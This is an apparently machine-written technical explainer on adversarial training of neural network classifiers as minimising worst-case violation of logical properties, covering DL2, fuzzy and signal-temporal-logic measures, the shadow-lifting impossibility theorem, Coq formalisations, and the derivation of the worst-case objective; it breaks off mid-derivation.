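# Adversarial training as a logical constraint: minimising the worst violation of a property near each training example

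## Background: classifiers, small perturbations and logical properties

Adversarial training trains a neural network to keep its behaviour when someone changes its input slightly. For each training example, a search algorithm looks for a small change that makes the network's output worse, and the training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce that effect. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

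Adversarial training can also be understood in terms of logic. A robustness requirement states that the network's output has a certain property for every input close enough to a given example, which covers infinitely many inputs. Training needs a number that can decrease gradually, which "true" or "false" doesn't provide. The requirement becomes such a number if we replace truth with a measure of how badly the property fails, and "for every input" with the largest value of that measure near the example. Minimising the average of this number over the training data is a form of adversarial training that lets us choose the property, while the usual version only uses the property that the predicted class is correct.

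### Networks, scores and losses

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list of numbers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes this function as a graph of simple operations. Some multiply their inputs by constants and add the results. Others apply a fixed nonlinear function such as $\max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The adjustable constants are the network's weights, and θ is the usual symbol for all of them together.

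A classifier is a network with one output per class. Its raw outputs are scores of any size, positive or negative, known as logits. The softmax function turns logits $s_1, \dots, s_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_k}}$$

Each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is always the one with the largest logit.

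Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a loss on labelled examples. A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is and responds to small changes. The number of mistakes would be a poor choice because a tiny change in θ usually leaves it the same, so it doesn't show how to adjust the weights. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true class $y$. This loss is 0 when $p_y = 1$, about 0.69 when $p_y = 0.5$, and about 4.6 when $p_y = 0.01$.

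Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and each step moves the weights against it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, (\text{average loss})$$

The step size η is the learning rate. Training is slow if η is too small, but the weights jump back and forth past the good values if it is too large. An attacker can also hold the weights fixed and compute the slopes of the loss with respect to the *input* to find which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

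A classifier with two inputs and two classes makes a convenient running example, since every quantity in it is easy to work out by hand. Let its weights be $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.3$, and define its margin as

$$m(x) = w \cdot x + b = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.3.$$

The margin is the score of the positive class minus the score of the negative class. The classifier predicts "positive" when $m(x)$ is at least 0 and "negative" otherwise. For example, the input $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ belongs to the positive class. Its clean margin, the margin on the unaltered input, is $1.0 - 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.5$, so the prediction is correct. With logits of 0.5 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class, softmax gives the positive class a probability of about 0.62, and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.47.

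### Adversarial examples and the ball

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) explains an adversarial example with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly. After a small, carefully designed change to the picture, the network gives it a wrong label, although the two versions can look identical to a human. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case".

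Small changes chosen to cause errors can reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than much larger random changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the two on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, each 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

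Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and every weight has size 0.05. If each pixel moves by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the score, the total change is $784 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 3.92$. If each pixel moves by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is about 0.14. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are similar enough for this adding up of small changes to be the main cause of the weakness.

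"Small" needs a definition. The one used most often here is the l-infinity distance, which is the largest difference in any single coordinate:

$$\|z - x\|_\infty = \max_i |z_i - x_i|$$

The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) differ by 1 in the first coordinate and by 2 in the second, so their l-infinity distance is 2. (Their ordinary straight-line distance, which mathematicians call l2, is √5, about 2.24.) The ball of radius ε around an example $x$ is the set of all inputs within that distance:

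$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, z : \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Despite its name, the ball is a square with two inputs, a cube with three, and a 784-dimensional box with 784 pixels. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) call it an "ε-cube" in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*. In an image, all pixels may change at once, each up or down by at most ε. For the two-input classifier with ε = 0.1, the ball around (0.5, 0.2) is the square whose first coordinate runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and whose second runs from 0.1 to 0.3.

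The choice of distance determines which changes count as small. Albarghouthi gives the example of a bright dot on the black background of a digit. The dot changes a pixel from 0 to 1, so an l-infinity ball must have radius 1 to contain the dotted image, and it then also contains the all-black image, the all-white image and everything between them. An l2 ball of radius 1 can contain the dotted image while excluding the all-black and all-white images. The l-infinity ball is therefore a good fit for faint changes spread over the whole image but a poor fit for large changes in one spot.

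### Properties as logical formulas

Nobody can write down a formula for what makes an image a picture of a cat, which is why people train networks for the task in the first place. What they can write down, as Albarghouthi points out, are partial requirements that any good network ought to meet. A property, written φ, is a statement about the network's output that is true or false at a given input. The simplest properties are comparisons between numbers, such as $m(z) \ge 0$. Logic supplies a few symbols for building larger statements out of smaller ones:

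| Formula | Read as | True when |
|---|---|---|
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | both hold |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ | at least one of them holds, possibly both |
| ¬φ | not φ | φ fails |
| ∀z ∈ S. φ(z) | for all z in S, φ holds | φ holds at every point of the set S |
| ∃z ∈ S. φ(z) | there exists a z in S where φ holds | φ holds at one or more points of S |

For a classifier of the ten digits, "the predicted class is 7" means that the logit for 7 exceeds each of the other nine logits (leaving ties aside). This is a compound statement made of nine comparisons joined by "and". Other properties use "or" because several outputs are acceptable. Flinkow and colleagues give the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft is dangerously close, the network must not advise "clear of conflict", so it may advise weak left or strong left or weak right or strong right.

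Robustness requirements take the form

$$\forall z \in B_\varepsilon(x). \; \varphi(z)$$

which reads: for all $z$ in the ball around $x$, φ holds. Such a statement is false exactly when there exists a $z$ in the ball at which φ fails, and any such $z$ is a counterexample. One counterexample settles the matter against the network. Successes at individual points do not settle it the other way, however many there are, because the ball contains infinitely many. For the two-input classifier the natural requirement is that $m(z) \ge 0$ for all $z$ in the ball around (0.5, 0.2). The clean margin of 0.5 establishes this at the centre of the square and leaves the rest of the square open.

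When φ is "the predicted class is the true class", a counterexample near a correctly classified image is an ordinary adversarial example. Other choices of φ may refer to the original example $x$ as well as to $z$. Flinkow and colleagues discuss the property that the output at $z$ differs from the output at $x$ by at most some amount δ. This property does not depend on the true label, so a network that gives the same wrong output throughout the ball satisfies it.

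### Three measures of how far a property holds

In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) separate three easily confused quantities. Let $X$ be a finite set of examples, and let $[\varphi(z)]$ equal 1 if $\varphi$ holds at $z$ and 0 if it fails.

Constraint accuracy is the share of randomly drawn points at which the property holds. One draws a set $S(x)$ of $n$ points uniformly from the ball around each example and averages:

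$$\text{constraint accuracy} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z \in S(x)} [\varphi(z)]$$

Constraint security is the share of examples for which an attack finds no counterexample. An attack $A$ is a search procedure that returns one point $A(x)$ in the ball, chosen to break the property if it can:

$$\text{constraint security} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} [\varphi(A(x))]$$

The value depends on the attack. Casadio and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input in repeated gradient steps and projects it back into the ball after each step.

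Verified satisfaction is the share of examples for which a verifier, a program that analyses whole sets of inputs at once, proves the property over the entire ball. Casadio and colleagues call their version "constraint satisfaction" and define it as the share of examples for which the property holds everywhere in the ball. They compute it with the verifier Marabou. The two definitions can give different values because a verifier may run out of time or use too coarse an approximation, and so fail to prove a property that holds.

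Constraint accuracy, constraint security and verified satisfaction can differ widely for the same network. Suppose we draw 100 random points in the ball around each of four examples. If every point satisfies the property in three of the balls and 98 do in the fourth, constraint accuracy is 398 out of 400, or 99.5%. If an attack finds counterexamples in two of the four balls, constraint security is 50%. If a verifier proves the property for one of the remaining two examples and reaches no result for the other, verified satisfaction is 25%.

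The names of these measures vary across the literature. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) reports a "constraint accuracy" that, as Casadio and colleagues point out, corresponds to constraint security, because it is measured with an attack rather than random sampling.

### Where the idea came from

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and were already training on them. They mixed a changing pool of these examples with the original digits, and a small network trained this way made under 1.2% errors on test data, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with only a standard penalty on large weights. In 2015 two groups, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban in *Understanding Adversarial Training* and Huang, Xu and colleagues in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, wrote training as a min-max problem: choose the weights that minimise the loss at the worst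 input near each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same formulation, which they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald, but searched for the worst input with many gradient steps where the earlier groups had used one. Research on language extended the approach to logical rules. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, worked with networks that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Contradiction should be symmetric, so they searched for pairs of sentences where the network gave a high probability of contradiction in one order and a low one in the other, used the gap to measure how badly the rule failed, and trained the network to shrink it. DL2, by Fischer and colleagues, generalised this approach.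 Its users write a property as comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not", require it for all inputs in a set such as a ball, and obtain a loss that is zero exactly when the property holds. Fischer and colleagues name two forerunners: Mądry's group, which had trained networks to satisfy one particular property, and Minervini and Riedel, who had searched for violations among sentences, where there are no gradient steps from one input to the next.

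## Turning a property into a measure of violation

### Why truth values give no direction

A score of 1 for failure and 0 for success has the same defect as a count of mistakes, because it usually stays the same when a small parameter change brings the classifier closer to satisfying the property. For example, the two-input classifier with margin $m(z) = 2z_1 - z_2 - 0.3$ fails the property $m(z) \ge 0$ at $z = (0.2, 0.4)$, where the margin is −0.3. Raising the constant term $b$ from −0.3 to −0.29 improves the margin to −0.29, but the score is still 1. The score's slope is zero everywhere except at $m(z) = 0$, where the score jumps and has no slope.

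The size of the shortfall, $\max(-m(z), 0)$, is more useful. It equals 0.3 at this input, and raising $b$ by 0.01 lowers it to 0.29. Its slopes with respect to $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are −0.2, −0.4 and −1, so a gradient step increases all three, which raises the margin. The shortfall is zero whenever the property holds.

A violation loss, written $L(\varphi)$, measures how badly an output violates a property φ. Fischer and colleagues require it to be zero exactly when φ holds and differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points without a slope take up no volume. These conditions aren't sufficient, because a score that is 0 when φ holds and 1 when it fails meets both, yet its slope is zero almost everywhere and so can't guide training. The loss also needs a non-zero slope where φ fails, and it should shrink as the output comes closer to satisfying φ.

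It is easy to define a loss that measures how badly a single inequality is violated. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for doing this for any formula, by computing the formula's loss from the losses of its parts.

### The rules of DL2

In DL2 the smallest parts of a formula are terms. A term is any real-valued expression that is differentiable almost everywhere in the input and the weights, such as a constant, a logit or a sum of several class probabilities. Comparisons between terms $t$ and $t'$ give the basic losses, and the connectives combine them:

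| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| $t \le t'$ | $\max(t - t', 0)$ |
| $t \ne t'$ | $\xi$ if $t = t'$, otherwise 0 |
| $t = t'$ | the loss of $(t \le t') \wedge (t' \le t)$, which is $\lvert t - t' \rvert$ |
| $t < t'$ | the loss of $(t \le t') \wedge (t \ne t')$ |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | $L(\varphi) + L(\psi)$ |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | $L(\varphi) \cdot L(\psi)$ |

The constant ξ is any positive number.

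DL2 has no arithmetic rule for "not", so it rewrites the formula to remove negations. It replaces $\neg(\varphi \wedge \psi)$ with $\neg\varphi \vee \neg\psi$ and $\neg(\varphi \vee \psi)$ with $\neg\varphi \wedge \neg\psi$, and cancels double negations, until each remaining "not" is directly in front of a comparison. It then replaces each negated comparison with its opposite, so $\neg(t \le t')$ becomes $t' < t$, $\neg(t < t')$ becomes $t' \le t$, and $=$ and $\ne$ change places. An implication "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" can be written as $\neg\varphi \vee \psi$ and translated in the same way.

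The extra step is necessary because $L(\neg\varphi)$ can't be computed from $L(\varphi)$ alone. The true statements $3 \le 4$ and $3 \le 10$ both have loss 0, but their negations, $4 < 3$ and $10 < 3$, have losses 1 and 7. No function can map 0 to both 1 and 7.

### Why the loss is zero exactly when the property holds

The central theorem about DL2 is that $L(\varphi) = 0$ if and only if φ holds. Fischer and colleagues note that this follows from the construction. The full proof uses induction to show the slightly stronger claim that $L(\varphi)$ is never negative and is zero exactly when φ holds. We check this claim for comparisons, then show that each connective preserves it.

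- For $t \le t'$, the loss $\max(t - t', 0)$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $t - t' \le 0$.
- For $t \ne t'$, the loss is either 0 or the positive number ξ, and it is 0 exactly when the terms differ.
- For $\varphi \wedge \psi$, suppose the claim holds for both parts. A sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative, and it is zero exactly when both numbers are zero, which means that both parts hold.
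- For $\varphi \vee \psi$, suppose the same. A product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative, and it is zero exactly when at least one of them is zero, which means that at least one part holds.

Equality and strict inequality are conjunctions of comparisons, so the third step covers them. Rewriting a negation gives a logically equivalent formula and either removes the "not" or moves it onto a smaller formula. The rewriting therefore ends with a formula that contains no "not", and the four steps apply to that formula, which completes the proof.

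The proof depends on the losses being non-negative. If one part could have a loss of −2, it could cancel another part's loss of 2, and the sum would be zero even though the second part was violated.

### The jump at a tie

Strict inequality makes the loss discontinuous. Let $d = t - t'$, so that $t < t'$ means $d < 0$. The loss is $d$ when $d$ is positive, ξ when $d$ is zero, and 0 when $d$ is negative. With ξ = 1, the loss is 0.01 at $d = 0.01$, 1 at $d = 0$, and 0 at $d = -0.01$. A tie therefore has a higher loss than a miss by 0.5, although the tie is closer to satisfying the property.

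The spike at $d = 0$ keeps the theorem true, since a tie violates $t < t'$ and so can't have zero loss. It doesn't help training, because ξ doesn't appear in the slope on either side of the tie. The loss for $t \ne t'$ consists only of this spike, so it gives gradient descent no direction. If a clear gap between two terms matters, it is better to require $t \le t' - \delta$ with a small positive δ. This loss is continuous, and its slope stays nonzero until the gap reaches δ.

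### Ranking violations: sums and products, maxima and minima

Fischer and colleagues give an example that uses "or". CIFAR-100 is a collection of small images in 100 classes, including baby, boy and woman but not "people". Adding up the probabilities of the human classes gives a probability $p$ of "people", and the requirement is that the network be nearly certain either way: $p < \epsilon \vee p > 1 - \epsilon$. With ε = 0.05 and $p$ strictly between 0.05 and 0.95, the DL2 loss is

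$$(p - 0.05)(0.95 - p).$$

At $p = 0.3$ the loss is $0.25 \times 0.65 = 0.1625$. The slope is $1 - 2p = 0.4$, so gradient descent lowers $p$, towards the nearer of the two acceptable regions. At $p = 0.7$ the slope is −0.4, so gradient descent raises $p$. At $p = 0.5$ the slope is zero, even though the loss is at its maximum of 0.2025. The theorem establishes where the loss is zero but does not guarantee a useful slope at every violation.

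A sum and a product are not the only operations that the induction would accept. The larger of two non-negative losses is zero exactly when both are zero, and the smaller is zero exactly when at least one is. A logic with maximum for "and" and minimum for "or" would therefore agree with DL2 about which outputs have the property. It would disagree about which violations are worse:

| Violations of the parts | Connective | DL2 | Maximum or minimum |
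|---|---|---|---|
| one of nine parts by 0.5 | and | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all nine parts by 0.1 | and | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| two parts, by 0.1 and 4 | or | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| two parts, by 0.5 each | or | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The nine parts could be the nine comparisons in "the predicted class is 7". The violation is larger under DL2 when all nine fail narrowly than when one fails clearly, while the opposite is true under the maximum. The order of the two "or" rows also reverses between the logics. This matters for adversarial training because the worst input in a ball under one logic may not be the worst under another.

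Sums, maximums and products also have different slopes. A sum gives every violated comparison a slope of 1, so training works on all of them at once. A maximum gives a nonzero slope only to the largest violation. A product gives each part a slope equal to the product of the others. For violations of 0.1 and 4, the slopes are 4 and 0.1, so training works mostly on the alternative that is nearly satisfied.

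Products are sensitive to scale. Four alternatives that each fail by 0.1 have a joint loss of 0.0001 and slopes of 0.001, while four that each fail by 10 have a joint loss of 10,000 and slopes of 1,000. The loss also depends on how a property is written. Joining φ to itself with "and" doubles its loss, while joining it to itself with "or" squares it.

### Fuzzy logics

Fuzzy logics give each statement a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so one minus the truth value can serve as a loss. They differ mainly in their connectives. For statements with truth values $a$ and $b$, Gödel's logic uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The product logic uses $ab$ and $a + b - ab$, the formulas for independent probabilities. Łukasiewicz's logic uses $\max(a + b - 1, 0)$ and $\min(a + b, 1)$, and Yager's logic generalises it with an extra parameter.

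A bounded range causes a problem when formulas compare arbitrary real numbers, because each difference has to be mapped into the interval from 0 to 1. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, give an example in which the false comparison $5 \le 3$ has truth value 0.75. Its negation is true but receives only $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. Gödel's logic is still sound in their sense, meaning that a formula with value exactly 1 is true. It isn't complete, because a true formula may have a value below 1, and training would then keep adjusting the network to satisfy a requirement that already holds.

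Łukasiewicz's logic isn't sound, because it can treat a false statement as completely true. For example, the false comparison $5 \le 3$ has a value of 0.75. Joining it to itself with "or" gives a sum of 1.5, which the formula caps at 1, the value for complete truth.

Cutting values off at the ends of the interval also flattens the slopes. Fischer and colleagues show this with Probabilistic Soft Logic, an earlier system that uses the same "and" as Łukasiewicz logic. Their example requires two numbers $x_0$ and $x_1$, each between 0 and 1, to both equal 1. Probabilistic Soft Logic scores this as $\max(x_0 + x_1 - 1, 0)$. At (0.2, 0.2) the score and its slopes are zero, so a gradient method that starts there can't move. The DL2 loss at the same point is $\lvert x_0 - 1 \rvert + \lvert x_1 - 1 \rvert = 1.6$, with slope −1 in each variable, so gradient descent raises both numbers.

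### Signed measures

DL2's loss is zero whether a property holds by a wide or a narrow margin. For the two-input classifier, margins of 0.5 and 0.001 both give loss 0. A signed measure preserves this difference by using positive numbers for satisfaction and negative numbers for violation.

Signed measures come from Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "the robot always eventually returns to this region". The traditional measure gives $t \le t'$ the value $t' - t$. It uses the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and a change of sign for "not". Over time, "always" is a minimum and "eventually" is a maximum. Larger values are better, unlike with a loss, so training would minimise the negative of this measure.

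Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, criticise using the minimum to guide a learning algorithm. Suppose that two requirements both have value −1. If the algorithm improves one of them to −0.5, the minimum is still −1 and does not reflect the progress. They call this the shadowing problem.

Their replacement is a weighted average that favours the smallest value. Let $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_M$ be the values of the parts and let $\rho_{\min}$ be the smallest. The distance of each part from the smallest, relative to its size, is $d_i = (\rho_i - \rho_{\min}) / \lvert \rho_{\min} \rvert$, and each part gets the weight $w_i = e^{-\nu d_i}$. The value of the conjunction is

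$$\frac{w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_M v_M}{w_1 + \dots + w_M},$$

where $v_i = \rho_i$ if every part is positive, and $v_i = \rho_{\min}\, e^{-d_i}$ if some part is negative. If the smallest value is exactly zero, the conjunction has the value zero too.

The positive constant ν controls how strongly the smallest value dominates. Averaging $\rho_{\min}\, e^{-d_i}$ instead of $\rho_i$ keeps the result negative whenever any part is violated, even if other parts have large positive values.

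With ν = 3, the setting in their experiments, the conjunction of −1 and −1 is −1. Improving one part to −0.5 raises it to about −0.93, so the improvement now counts. But improving that part further to 0 lowers the conjunction to about −0.97, and improving it to 1 brings the conjunction almost back to −1. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that this reversal is unavoidable for any "and" with all the properties they require, including smoothness and the same behaviour at every scale.

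### Shadow-lifting and the impossibility theorem

Varnai and Dimarogonas call an "and" *shadow-lifting* if improving any single part improves the whole when all parts start from the same non-zero value. Formally, if $A(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_M)$ is the value of the conjunction, then

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial \rho_i} > 0 \quad \text{at } \rho_1 = \dots = \rho_M = \rho, \text{ for every } i \text{ and every } \rho \ne 0.$$

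The definition only concerns points where the parts are equal. Their own "and" meets it because its slope with respect to each part is $1/M$ at those points, even though it can decrease elsewhere as a part increases.

Ordinary "and" has two other properties that a logician would like $A$ to keep. It is idempotent, meaning that "φ and φ" is equivalent to φ, which requires $A(a, a) = a$. It is also associative, meaning that the grouping of three parts doesn't matter, which requires $A(A(a, b), c) = A(a, A(b, c))$. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that no connective can have both properties and also be shadow-lifting.

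Their example compares the values $\{1, 1, 1+\epsilon\}$ with $\{1, 1+\epsilon, 1+\epsilon\}$. If "and" is associative and idempotent, we can merge the repeated values, so both lists reduce to $\{1, 1+\epsilon\}$ and must have the same score. But the second list is better in one place and should score higher.

A short calculation makes the conflict precise for two parts, assuming that $A$ is differentiable where they are equal. Let α and β be the slopes of $A$ in its two arguments at the point $(a, a)$. Idempotence means that raising both arguments by ε raises the result by ε, so $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Shadow-lifting makes both slopes positive, so β lies strictly between 0 and 1. Now let $c = A(a, a + \epsilon)$, which is approximately $a + \beta\epsilon$ for small ε. Associativity and idempotence give

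$$A(a, c) = A(a, A(a, a+\epsilon)) = A(A(a, a), a+\epsilon) = A(a, a+\epsilon) = c.$$

But the slope gives $A(a, c) \approx a + \beta(c - a) \approx a + \beta^2\epsilon$. The two results agree only if $\beta^2 = \beta$, which is impossible for a number strictly between 0 and 1.

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove a related limit on smoothness. Suppose that a signed "and" is idempotent and that its sign correctly shows whether the conjunction holds. Its value at $(0, b)$ must be zero for every positive $b$, because the sign changes there. If it were smooth at $(0, 0)$, both of its slopes there would be zero, and its value at $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ would be negligible compared with $\epsilon$. But by idempotence, this value is $\epsilon$. Any such measure therefore has a kink at $(0, 0)$, where both requirements are on the border between true and false.

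Shadow-lifting alone doesn't guarantee good learning. In a simulated task, Varnai and Dimarogonas had a robot learn to visit two regions repeatedly, with 25 runs for each measure and each level of guidance. When their measure led to a solution, it was 20–25% faster than the minimum. Without guidance, however, it led to a feasible solution in only 60% of runs, against 84% for the minimum and 48% for an older shadow-lifting measure based on averages. With weak guidance, the older measure managed 28%, while the other two reached 100%. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the older measure gives too much reward for large gains on one requirement while another still fails. Results from one small robot task may not hold for neural network classifiers, but they show that a smoother signal can lead an algorithm to the wrong solution.

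### Log-sum-exp connectives

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, keep associativity and shadow-lifting and give up idempotence by a controlled amount. In Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) lower values are truer, as with a loss, but values can be negative. The comparison $t \le t'$ becomes $t - t'$, and "not" changes the sign. The connectives are

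$$a \wedge b = \frac{1}{p} \log\left(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\right), \qquad a \vee b = -\frac{1}{p} \log\left(e^{-pa} + e^{-pb}\right),$$

where $p$ is a positive number called the hardness. As $p$ grows, "and" approaches the maximum and "or" approaches the minimum. (The plain sum is also available in QLL, as a second kind of "and".)

The slopes of "and" are the softmax of $pa$ and $pb$. If two comparisons fail by 0.5 and 0.3 and the hardness is 5, the conjunction is about 0.56, which is between the maximum of 0.5 and DL2's sum of 0.8. The slopes are about 0.73 and 0.27, so reducing either violation lowers the conjunction, but reducing the worse one lowers it faster. Both slopes are positive at all finite values, which is stronger than the original definition of shadow-lifting requires.

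At finite hardness $p$, the connectives introduce an offset of $(\log 2)/p$ when they join a value $a$ to itself: "and" gives $a + (\log 2)/p$, and "or" gives $a - (\log 2)/p$. At hardness 5 the offset is about 0.14, which can change the sign of a value near zero. If two comparisons both hold with value −0.1, their conjunction is about +0.04, which counts as a violation. If both fail with value 0.1, their disjunction is about −0.04, which counts as satisfied. The theorem of Flinkow and colleagues that a value of at most zero means "true" therefore applies only at infinite hardness, where the connectives are exactly the maximum and the minimum.

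The property for robustness of a classifier's prediction consists only of comparisons joined by "and". Because log-sum-exp is never smaller than the maximum, a value of zero or less at an input guarantees that every comparison holds there, despite the approximation error. The error does make the condition stricter. With nine equal comparisons at hardness 5, each must hold by about 0.44 before the value reaches zero. The guarantee does not extend to formulas containing "or".

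The following table compares the logics. The last column says which of the three conflicting properties their "and" lacks.

| Logic | Range | True at | "And" | "Or" | "And" is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0 to 1 | 1 | minimum | maximum | shadow-lifting |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 to 1 | 1 | $\max(a+b-1, 0)$ | $\min(a+b, 1)$ | idempotent or shadow-lifting |
| Product | 0 to 1 | 1 | $ab$ | $a+b-ab$ | idempotent |
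| DL2 | 0 to ∞ | 0 | $a+b$ | $ab$ | idempotent |
| Traditional signed measure | −∞ to ∞ | 0 or more | minimum | maximum | shadow-lifting |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | −∞ to ∞ | 0 or more | weighted average | the same, with signs reversed | associative |
| QLL | −∞ to ∞ | 0 or less, at infinite hardness | log-sum-exp | log-sum-exp, with signs reversed | idempotent |

DL2 and the fuzzy logics have flat regions where a formula is fully satisfied, which can leave a search for counterexamples with no direction to follow. The last two logics in the table were designed to avoid this.

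### What proof assistants have checked

It is easy to make mistakes with this many definitions. In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) wrote six of these logics in a common language for the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They confirmed that both DL2's "and" and the signed "and" of Varnai and Dimarogonas are shadow-lifting, but that only the first is associative and only the second is idempotent.

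The work also exposed errors. The team had tried to prove Yager's logic sound by analogy with other fuzzy logics, but found while using Coq that it isn't. Some of their scaled comparisons could give values outside the interval from 0 to 1. The published proof of shadow-lifting for the signed measure covered only one of its two main cases. The team proved the other, which required adding L'Hôpital's rule to Coq's library.

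Negation is a problem for signed measures. Under the signed rules, $3 = 3$ has the value $-\lvert 3 - 3 \rvert = 0$, which counts as true. Its negation has the value $-0 = 0$, so both count as true. Affeldt and colleagues therefore proved soundness only for formulas without "not". Excluding zero from the range would remove the contradiction but create a point without a slope. DL2 has the same difficulty at ties, which is why it has the spike of height ξ.

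In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) extended the work in Rocq (formerly Coq) and proved that the signed "and" approaches the minimum as ν grows. In the earlier example with values −1 and −0.5, raising ν from 3 to 20 moves the result from −0.93 to about −0.99998. In the limit, the signed "and" becomes associative and loses shadow-lifting, as the impossibility theorem requires.

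They also gave DL2 deduction rules and proved them sound. The rules leave out DL2's product "or", because it isn't the dual of the sum under negation, and add the minimum and maximum as connectives. They consider DL2 and the product logic the most promising candidates for combining shadow-lifting with a good logical theory. Both lack idempotence, so anyone writing a property for them has to remember that a requirement stated twice counts twice.

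## From "for every input in the ball" to an average of maxima

A violation loss is computed for a single input, but a robustness requirement covers every input in a ball around each training example. To get a single number for training, Fischer and colleagues start from the probability that a randomly drawn example has no counterexample in its ball, and change it step by step until gradient descent can optimise it.

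### The derivation

Let $D$ be the distribution that produces the examples, and let $\varphi_\theta(z)$ be the statement that the network with weights θ has the property at $z$. For a robustness requirement, the steps are:

1. Choose the weights that maximise the probability that the property holds throughout the ball:
$$\max_\theta \; \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\forall z \in B_\varepsilon(x). \; \varphi_\theta(z)\right]$$

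2. Equivalently, minimise the probability that the ball contains a counterexample:
$$\min_\theta \; \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\exists z \in B_\varepsilon(x). \; \neg\varphi_\theta(z)\right]$$

3. Write this probability as the expected value of a maximum, where $[\neg\varphi_\theta(z)]$ is 1 if the property fails at $z$ and 0 if it holds:
$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\max_{z \in B_\varepsilon(x)} [\neg\varphi_\theta(z)]\right]$$

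4. Replace the 0/1 indicator with the violation loss:
$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\max_{z \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\varphi_\theta)(z)\right]$$

5. Replace the unknown distribution with the $n$ training examples:
$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{z \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} L(\varphi_\theta)(z)$$

The last line is the worst-case objective.

Nothing is lost in the first three steps. The probabilities in steps 1 and 2 add up to 1, so the weights that maximise one minimise the other. In step 3, the maximum of the indicator is 1 if the ball contains at least one counterexample and 0 if it contains none, and the expected value of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. If three of ten equally likely examples have a counterexample, both the probability and the expected value are 0.3. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively*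 (2025) uses the same link between "there exists" and a maximum to reason about programs. It extends "there exists" from truth values to arbitrary quantities by taking the supremum, which is the smallest number that no value exceeds. (A continuous loss always reaches its supremum on the ball, so here it is a maximum.)

Step 4 does not change what a loss of zero means. The violation loss is never negative and is zero exactly when the property holds, so its maximum is zero exactly when the property holds throughout the ball. The final average is therefore zero exactly when no training example has a counterexample in its ball. But step 4 can change the ranking of networks that do have counterexamples. Step 5 is the usual estimate of an expected value from a sample, and it does not establish how the network behaves near examples outside the training set.

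### The exact worst case of a linear classifier

Training usually relies on a search that only approximates the inner maximum, but for a linear classifier the maximum has a simple formula. Moving the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$ changes the margin by $w_1\delta_1 + \dots + w_d\delta_d$. Each coordinate can move independently by up to ε, so the smallest possible value of the term $w_i\delta_i$ is $-\varepsilon\lvert w_i \rvert$. Choosing every coordinate this way gives

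$$\min_{z \in B_\varepsilon(x)} m(z) = m(x) - \varepsilon\left(\lvert w_1 \rvert + \dots + \lvert w_d \rvert\right).$$

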